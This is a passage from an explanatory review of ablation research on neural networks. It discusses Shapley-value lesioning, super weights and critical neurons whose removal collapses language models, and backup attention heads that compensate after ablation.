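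Fakhar and Hilgetag produced the network's wiring with an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which adds, removes and adjusts neurons and connections over many generations and keeps the networks that score best. The final network had 51 working connections, and some neurons had connections to themselves. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. With its weights shuffled, it scored only 129. So the network had learned something about the game, but it played poorly, and a lesion that reduced it to random play would lower its score by only 189 points.

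In the first design, the researchers cut one connection at a time or silenced one neuron at a time by disabling its connections, without retraining the network. After each lesion, the network played 8,192 games, in 512 sets of 16. Silencing input −1 or input −9 (inputs have negative labels) did more damage than silencing any other neuron. Silencing neuron 4 or input −5 raised the score, and silencing most of the others, including neuron 0, changed it little.

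The results for connections didn't fit this ranking. The most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. But silencing neuron 0, which cuts all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 strongly excites it, but its inhibitory self-connection keeps its activation low enough for the player to choose other actions. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-connection, input −4 pushed neuron 0 above the other outputs and the player mostly stopped acting. Silencing the whole neuron removes both the excitation and the inhibition, so the player keeps playing. The table simplifies this by scoring normal play as 1 and inaction as 0.

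| Connection from −4 to 0 | Self-connection of 0 | Play | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | Mostly inactive | 0 |
| Cut | Intact | Normal | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | Normal | 1 |

Cutting the second connection therefore repairs the damage from cutting the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats published in 1966. Researchers who lesion one part at a time would miss the last row of the table and conclude that the self-connection is essential and the connection from −4 is irrelevant.

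### Averaging over combinations

In the second design, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many parts at once and gave each part a Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine adding the parts of a network one by one in some order and recording how much the score changes as each part goes in. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

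φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are working, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. Two parts that change the score equally when added to any set of other parts get equal values, and a part that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two. The values of all the parts add up to the intact network's score minus its score with every part lesioned. Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a value of 80 as 23% of the network's 337 points, which is correct only if the network scores zero with every part lesioned.

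Two units can be added in only two orders, so each unit in the redundant and joint pairs has a value of 1/2, the average of its contributions in the two orders. In the redundant pair, the first unit added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, and in the joint pair the reverse is true. The redundant units no longer look irrelevant, but they have the same values as two units that can't work without each other.

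The simplified scores for neuron 0 show how a value can be negative. Adding the connection from −4 first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and adding it second leaves the score at 1, so its value is −1/2. Adding the self-connection first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is +1/2.

With 19 neurons there are 524,288 combinations, and with 51 connections there are more than 2 × 10¹⁵. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated the values from random orders:

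1. Draw a random order of the parts.
2. Lesion the parts of the intact network in that order, leaving the earlier lesions in place, and measure the score after each one.
3. Credit each part with the drop in score when it was lesioned.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the drops for each part.

They drew 1,000 orders for the neurons and another 1,000 for the connections, which gave around 70,000 combinations of lesions. This time neuron 0 ranked first and input −4 had a negative value. Among the connections, the self-connection of neuron 0 had the highest value, and the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value.

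Neuron 0 can rank first here and still look unimportant under single lesions, because silencing it in the intact network is only one of the cases in the average, with a weight of 1/19. The rest of its value comes from networks in which at least one other neuron is already silent.

Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's high rank to its self-connection, since nearly all its other connections had negligible values. But the brake alone can't explain why damaged networks play better with neuron 0 than without it, because silencing the neuron always removes the brake and the drive together. The values for the connections are easier to interpret, because lesioning connections separates the brake from the drive.

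Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more. This agreement could have made the single lesions look more trustworthy than they were. Neither measurement picked out neuron 0, and the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values.

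### Recovering the interactions

To find out how parts work together, Fakhar and Hilgetag used an extension of the method that compares a pair's joint value with the value of each member when the other is lesioned:

Iᵢⱼ = φ(i and j as one part) − φ(i, with j lesioned) − φ(j, with i lesioned)

For the two pairs worked by hand, this gives the same interactions as before. In the redundant pair, each unit is worth 1 without the other, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the joint pair, each unit is worth 0 alone, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In a larger network, each term is an average over combinations of the remaining parts.

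The simplified scores for neuron 0 also give an interaction of +1, so the mechanism can't be inferred from the sign alone. The two cases differ in their separate terms. A unit in the joint pair contributes 0 when its partner is lesioned, while the connection from −4 contributes −1 when the self-connection is lesioned.

Fakhar and Hilgetag computed the interaction for all 1,275 pairs of connections. The strongest positive interaction was between neuron 0's self-connection and the connection from −4. They also found several other pairs in which one connection had a negative value when the other was lesioned and a positive value when the other was intact. However, they looked for these pairs only among interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they acknowledge was arbitrary and directly affected how many they found.

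They argue that such paradoxical effects may be common, because a simple pattern of connections is enough to produce one. But their evidence comes from one evolved network, and they describe its wiring as wasteful, since evolution counteracted the harmful connection when it could have removed it. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces the same pattern.

### Filters, experts and features in larger models

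Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They used mean ablation and took two shortcuts. When removing filters in a given order, they stopped once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. They also wanted to find only the 100 most important filters, so they kept sampling only those that might or might not belong in that group.

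Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing small groups of neurons can disable language models too. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance to a single class, such as zebras or carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing the filters that had done the most damage when removed alone. This is direct evidence that testing filters in combination ranks them better than testing them alone, at least for choosing which group to remove.

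Removing filters with negative values can also improve a network. In a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative contributions to accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues also studied a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, separate subnetworks of which the model uses two for each token. They estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, using tasks in arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities. One early expert mattered for all three tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

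They then tested the arithmetic ranking on school maths problems, which the intact model answered with about 65% accuracy. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranking expert did about as much damage. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones. But this test doesn't compare it with a ranking from single removals, so it doesn't show whether testing combinations was worth the extra work.

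Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured joint effects directly in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov ablated features, like those Mueller traced in Pythia 70M, instead of neurons. The features were ablated one at a time and in triples, with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. Those in a triple were usually linked to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov measured how much the features of layer 17 changed, then divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the single effects. A ratio of 1 would mean that the effects add up.

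In an earlier companion study, the combined effect of removing two features was a median of 0.74 times the sum of their single effects. For triples linked to a single process, the average ratio was 0.59. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of about 1.5 and removing three about 1.8, so the third would add only about 0.3. Of 5,000 effects on layer-17 features, only seven were larger than the sum of the single effects.

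Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as a sign of massive redundancy, but redundancy normally makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, as Meyes and colleagues found for their digit classifier. The joint pair produces a low ratio, because its joint effect is only half the sum of its single effects. For the same reason, the near absence of ratios above 1 doesn't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once.

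The features may well carry overlapping information, but the low ratios don't establish it, because they can have other causes. If the layer-0 feature acts mainly through the layer-5 feature, removing the first already removes much of what the second does. Because the formula ignores signs, features with opposite effects also give a low ratio, even when their effects add up exactly. For example, effects of +2 and −1 combine to +1, which is a third of their summed sizes. The study also tested only eight triples and chose them by their biological labels, although eight of the 20 most connected features in layer 5 had no label.

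### Cost, sampling error and broken networks

Sampling makes Shapley values feasible in large models, but they still take a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues' analysis of Mixtral took almost nine days on one high-end GPU. It used 1,000 orders of 256 experts, which required up to 256,000 evaluations. Removing each expert once would require only 256, or about 13 minutes at the same rate. Ghorbani and Zou's analysis of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. Interactions take even more computation, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders to estimate them instead of 1,000. This made the sampling errors about three times as large, because they shrink with the square root of the number of orders.

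The error matters most for parts with small values. Ghorbani and Zou's bound on it has two terms. One depends on how much a filter's contribution varies between orders, and the other only on the number of samples. After 3,000 orders, the second term alone is about 0.23 percentage points of accuracy at the 90% confidence level they used, while an average filter's share of the network's 74% accuracy is about 0.004 points. The bound is pessimistic. When they checked the faster algorithm against fuller sampling on a smaller network, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Still, such values are much safer for picking out the few most important filters than for ranking the thousands with values near zero.

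A third problem, which more samples don't solve, is that many of the combinations leave the network too damaged to work. Removing a random tenth of Inception-v3's filters destroyed its accuracy, and most of Ghorbani and Zou's removal orders reached the stopping threshold before they had removed 1,500 of the 17,216 filters. In more than nine out of ten orders, a given filter therefore comes up only after the network has failed and its contribution counts as zero, so its value depends on the few orders in which it comes up early. That is probably an advantage, because a lightly damaged network is more like the one people use.

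Fakhar and Hilgetag follow each lesioning order until every neuron is silent, so about half of the combinations used to calculate a neuron's value have at least half the network missing. The weights evolved in a complete network and were not selected to work with so many neurons missing. A high value may therefore reflect how a neuron behaves in networks that would never exist outside the experiment.

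One way to reduce this problem is to train the network with some of its parts switched off. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, in this case half of them. Its accuracy was 95% instead of 98%, and it kept working after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-valued. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined its performance. Dropout also moved the Shapley values closer to zero, so the values from a network trained this way can't replace those of the original.

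For neuron 0, Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values and interactions to identify two of the 51 connections. They then checked the mechanism by cutting only those two, separately and together, and recording the activity of the neurons involved, so the explanation doesn't depend on heavily damaged networks.

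## Single weights and small groups of neurons that disable a language model

Deleting one weight from a language model with billions of them usually makes no measurable difference. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has an exception among its 6.7 billion weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set that weight to zero, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

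Yu and colleagues call this a super weight. Removing it cut accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, from 73.5% to 0.5%. They describe the model's accuracy without the weight as guessing, which is slightly too strong, because it still scored over 39% on two science tests with four options per question, where chance is 25%.

### Massive activations

The super weight is in the MLP of layer 2, the third layer, since the numbering starts at 0. It is one of the 4,096 outgoing weights of hidden neuron 7003, and it connects that neuron to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. The matrix that holds all the outgoing weights in an MLP is its down-projection. The number that the MLP writes to coordinate j of the stream is

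yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ

where xₖ is the activation of neuron k and wⱼₖ is its weight to that coordinate. In layer 2, neuron 7003 has an unusually high activation and the super weight amplifies it, so this one product supplies nearly all of the sum.

The result is a massive activation, a value far larger than the others in the stream. Later layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so the value persists through the rest of the model. It has the same size and appears in the same place whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%.

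The massive activation also makes the super weight easy to find. Testing every weight in Llama-7B at one run per second would take more than 200 years, but Yu and colleagues needed only one prompt. They recorded the largest input and the largest output of each layer's down-projection and looked for a layer where both spiked. The neuron at the input spike and the coordinate at the output spike together identify the weight. They zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the large activations had mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

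Without its super weight, Llama-7B gives higher probabilities to common function words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

To test whether the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight and restored the activation by hand. They calculated that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That may be too high. Two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal while the other five remain far below, which looks like a copying error. Without those two, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, about a tenth of the way back to the intact model's on a logarithmic scale. The super weight must therefore do more than create the massive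 activation, perhaps because it also affects the same coordinate at every other token.

### Super weights in other models

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026) reports zeroing published super weights in five models, all of which collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13.1 to 47,951 and Phi-3-mini's from 9.5 to 3,543, while the perplexities of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became too large to compute. The experiment zeroed one weight in Mistral-7B but between two and six at once in each of the other models, so it doesn't show whether each weight in those four is critical alone.

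Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections of five other models, and this had no effect. This was true even of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest weights were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). A large weight contributes little if the neuron feeding it is barely active, so size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some language models have no super weights. Their null results can't support this, because they didn't use the activation search on those five models. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, provides better evidence. Wesel applied the activation search to several mixture-of-experts models, which, like Mixtral, use only some of their subnetworks for each token. All of them except Qwen3-MoE could still write coherent text after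 the candidate weights were set to zero.

Random memory faults can also reveal fragile weights. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of the small model OPT-125M, and perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 of 500 trials. The failures they traced involved weights that multiply one unusually large activation.

### Sensitivity and stored abilities

If a language model can't write without a particular weight, it may need that weight to use what it has learned about writing, but most of that knowledge must be stored elsewhere. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 different values, far too few to encode a vocabulary, let alone grammar.

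Training only a language model's sensitive weights can make it worse at the task it is trained on. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 supposed super weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, with all other weights frozen, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options. Accuracy on new questions fell to roughly chance, from 60.7% to about 25% in OLMo-1B and from 73.3% to about 26% in OLMo-7B. Also training the neighbours of these weights in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help.

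Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.2%. LoRA, a standard method that adjusts whole weight matrices through pairs of much smaller ones, reached 66.9% when applied to the attention layers. The number of trained weights and the choice of layer therefore can't explain the collapse.

This result warrants caution because the random control was a single run on one model. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers chose the trained weights, by size in one place and by Yu and colleagues' coordinates in another. Since Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, nearly all the trained weights must have come from another ranking.

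The step size is another problem. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, and more than a third of the supposed super weights changed by over 10%. A change that large has much more effect when the weight multiplies a large activation, so smaller steps might have worked.

Even if the result holds up, it shows where training works, not where an ability is stored. Training random weights improved the score, but that is no reason to think the model keeps its knowledge of science in those weights.

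OLMo-7B's score after losing two super weights is a more direct sign that knowledge can survive. Its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. The test counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model can pass without being able to write. In Wesel's experiment, Qwen3-MoE similarly wrote gibberish but scored above chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

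OLMo-7B may have done better than Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both fell to chance performance, because Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it. Subramanian and colleagues attribute its resilience to its size, but the other two models are about as large.

### Neurons that matter only together

A sweep over single weights would at least find Llama-7B's super weight, given enough time. It would miss the groups that Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their search has two stages:

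1. Add random noise to the numerical representation of a short text and record how much each activation changes. Repeat this 100 times and rank the activations by their average change.
2. Zero the top-ranked activation, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

In Llama-3.2-1B the search stopped at four activations, which Qin and colleagues call critical neurons. Zeroing all four raised perplexity from 17.7 to about 1.6 million. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the damaged model did much worse than guessing and must have given nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

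Qin and colleagues then tested every subset of the four in this model and in Llama-3.2-3B. The baselines differed slightly from those in the main experiment.

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

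If the effects of zeroing each one separately in Llama-3.2-1B added up on a logarithmic scale, zeroing all four would give a perplexity of about 19.6. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from interactions among the four, and nobody could have predicted it from the single removals. These are also two of the models in which Subramanian and colleagues found no super weights, although Qin and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions.

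The four critical neurons look like substitutes for one another, because the table shows that the model still works with any one of them in place. Qin and colleagues instead explain the collapse by suggesting that each neuron depends on the others. If that were so, zeroing any one of them should have disabled the group, as in the joint pair worked by hand earlier.

Larger models can decline visibly before they collapse. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and zeroed its three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two, which still made it the most likely answer. With all three zeroed, the probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

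The models vary a lot in how fragile they are. Several failed after losing three critical neurons, but Qwen2.5-32B had to lose 45, and even then its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. The search tests only the highest-ranked activations in order, so it might miss a smaller critical group.

Qin and colleagues describe three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of more than 1.1 billion. The model has about 2.4 million hidden neurons, 29,568 in each of its 80 MLPs. The larger figure appears to count nearly every intermediate value in the attention and MLP blocks once for each of about 115 tokens of text. The same rule reproduces the totals for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3-8B. The total therefore depends on the length of the text, so dividing by it is a poor way to measure how small a part of the network failed.

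Most of the critical "neurons" are outputs of the down-projections, the values that MLPs add to the residual stream, rather than hidden neurons. Massive activations also first appear in these outputs.

### Information or infrastructure

One possible explanation for these collapses is that the parts, like the attention head in Nanda's example, supply a constant that keeps all later layers in their normal range. If so, the collapse shows that the model needs the constant, but reveals little about how it processes any particular text.

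Normalisation could explain how losing one large value disrupts every later layer. Before each attention or MLP block, these models divide the stream by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. If the stream is (100, 1, 1, 1), its root mean square is about 50, and each 1 becomes 0.02. Replacing the 100 with 0 makes each 1 become 1.15 instead, about 58 times as large, while replacing it with −100 still gives 0.02.

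Qin and colleagues' own measurements partly fit this picture. They multiplied the seven critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Halving the activations did almost no harm. Reversing their sign raised perplexity almost fivefold, but this was far less harmful than removing them. If these activations carried detailed information about the text, reversing them should have been much more damaging. The model seems to depend mainly on the activations being roughly the right size, though their sign clearly matters too.

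Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons aren't just outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not outliers in scale, since an activation can be enormous at any precision. They also report that masking left the normalisation values exactly unchanged in every layer. Those values can hardly have been calculated from the activations, which must have changed for the output to collapse. Qin and colleagues may have measured the learned normalisation weights, which masking doesn't affect.

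Their best evidence against the infrastructure explanation comes from three models with at least 70 billion parameters, where zeroing up to 1,000 of the activations with the largest values raised perplexity far less than zeroing the few critical ones. Activation size alone therefore doesn't identify the critical neurons. But some large activations could still be infrastructure, even if most are not.

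Mean ablation would be a better test, because it should do almost no damage if a massive activation is the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment comes close to this test. The model only partly recovered, which suggests that the super weight does more than produce a constant activation.

Weights that a model needs in order to work can also have a specific function. Attention heads often attend heavily to the first token, and Wesel found that they did so less in Qwen3-MoE after its super weights were removed. But Wesel also notes that Yu and colleagues found no such connection, so the effect may depend on the model.

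When removing a critical part of a model makes everything fail at once, it is hard to tell what that part did. Without its critical neurons, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on all seven of Qin and colleagues' benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests where guessing would have earned some points. The scoring required coherent responses, and the damaged model produced only strings of backslashes. Its zeros in mathematics, science and general knowledge could therefore all reflect the same inability to write an answer.

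## Removing attention heads and the compensation that follows

Some attention heads contribute a lot to a model's answer, yet removing them barely changes it. The usual explanation is self-repair, in which later components change their contributions after an ablation, so the output changes less than expected. The earlier compensating unit, y = 3a − 2c with c copying a, is a minimal example, since removing a lowers y by only a third of what a adds directly.

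### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first clear instance in a language model. The paper studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Three late heads, called name movers, do most of the last step by attending to that name and copying it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head, both counted from 0.

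In the intact model, the right name scores 3.56 logits above the wrong one on average. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once, taking the averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4.

Wang and colleagues searched the damaged model for heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

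### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They used 1,209 prompts that each required recalling a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest.

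They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. If later layers only built on what an earlier layer supplies, the total effect of removing that layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, and probably larger. In most layers it was smaller.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLPs had been lowering the leading token's score in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

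The sum of these changes is the total compensation for an ablation. In the middle layers it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributes 1 logit would lower the output logit by only about 0.3. Compensation was most closely related to the direct effect at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Attention layers supplied much of the compensation when earlier layers were ablated, but nearly all of it came from the MLPs when layer 23 was ablated.

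McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two mechanisms with an output y = x + f, where x normally has the value u. In erasure, which is the compensating unit with complete cancellation, f is always −x, so y is 0 whatever happens to x. In strict self-repair, which is preemption, f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u when x changes, so y stays at u. Removing x alone doesn't change y in either case, so it can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

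### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and whole layers are a narrow basis for a general claim. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the text it was trained on. They resampled each head's output from unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and its replacement contributes almost nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the compensating unit, the same formula gives −1 − (−3) = 2.

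Many late heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Ablating the same head could lower the correct logit far more on one token than on another, or raise it. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much ablation changed the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits these results.

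Sometimes the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect. This happens when later components perform worse without the head's output. It counts as damage, although the formula gives negative self-repair.

#### Repair by normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair even though no attention head or MLP comes after them. (In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel.) The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the number that normalisation divides it by falls from S to S′, and the contributions of all the other components grow by a factor of S/S′:

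Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Removing it shrank the residual stream on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been increasing it.

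Across many layers, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they regard the figure as only a rough guide. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, so tokens where normalisation made things worse count as zero. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would make up for 0.15 under the first description and 0.09 under the second.

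#### Repair by MLP neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens, although that MLP has 11,008 neurons. Many of the most responsive neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, just as c does when a disappears. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

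The neurons that did the most repair differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. This complicates the claim that a few neurons do most of the repair, because in a layer of 11,008 neurons, the largest change on each token will often be big by chance. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out.

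### Why a model would have redundant parts

Ordinary use never removes a head, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a model that can cope with the loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout and the model still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may strengthen the effect in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can do without it.

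The choice of task may also make heads look more redundant than they are. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but heads that do different jobs across all text could still overlap on one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers move names in more general text, which fits this.

Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis they call iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the final output and each layer reduces the remaining error. If the head that normally moves a name is missing, that error remains, and a later head that can move the name does so. In support, they gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backup heads began to move names. They also added a head's output back into its own input in GPT-2 Medium, and the head contributed less, as expected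 if its output indicates that the task is already done. However, heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

#### Redundancy from hierarchical data

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the training data. They assume that text has hidden structure on at least two levels. A global variable, such as the topic of an article, influences local ones, such as the subject of each paragraph, and the next token depends on both levels. The context contains enough information to infer them, and separate passages give independent evidence about the topic. On a logarithmic scale, this evidence adds up:

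log p(z | x₁, …, xₘ) = log p(z) + Σ eᵢ(z, xᵢ) − log p(x₁, …, xₘ)

Here z is the global variable and eᵢ is the evidence that passage xᵢ provides about it. If "bishop" appears in one paragraph and "checkmate" in another, either word is a good clue that the article is about chess.

Two further assumptions concern the network. First, the gradients for different pieces of evidence must be nearly perpendicular, so that learning to use one piece barely disturbs the others. Rohweder and colleagues argue that different parts of the network will then specialise in different evidence. Second, the score of the correct token must show diminishing returns as more of these parts contribute to it. From these assumptions they derive that removing one specialised part does not, on average, lower the correct token's score. The theorem doesn't determine how large the compensation is.

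Diminishing returns alone don't justify a conclusion that strong. The smooth redundant pair from earlier has diminishing returns, but removing one unit still lowers the pair's output slightly. The conclusion would follow if the removed part's contribution averaged zero whatever the other parts were doing. If the part consistently helps, as a name mover does, diminishing returns imply only that the loss from removing it is smaller than its contribution would be on its own.

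The theorem also describes a redundant pair more than a compensating unit. In the theorem, the remaining specialised parts contribute exactly what they did before, and any adjustment happens in the function that combines them. In the compensating unit, c changes because a changed, which is closer to what McGrath and colleagues observed in the late MLPs.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Rohweder and colleagues trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence with similar surface statistics, but only the hierarchical kind had a global variable. When they zeroed single heads, later layers compensated clearly in the models trained on hierarchical data and hardly at all in the others. When they zeroed whole layers, the difference between the two groups was too weak to remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

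In a larger comparison, a model trained on sentences from a hierarchical grammar compensated more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. Compensation did not occur in a model trained on sequences where each token depends only on the few before it.

These results suggest that hierarchy encourages redundancy, but there is another possible explanation. Heads have less to do in a model trained on flat data, so removing one may leave little to compensate for. Rohweder and colleagues also checked the assumption about gradients by tracking the smallest similarity between any two heads' gradients. This can't establish the assumption, which requires every pair to be dissimilar, because the smallest value describes only the least similar pair.

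### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" occurs because some components oppose an earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier one ends that opposition. On this account, no component switches on in response to the damage, although the term suggests that one does.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict.

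#### The dose axis

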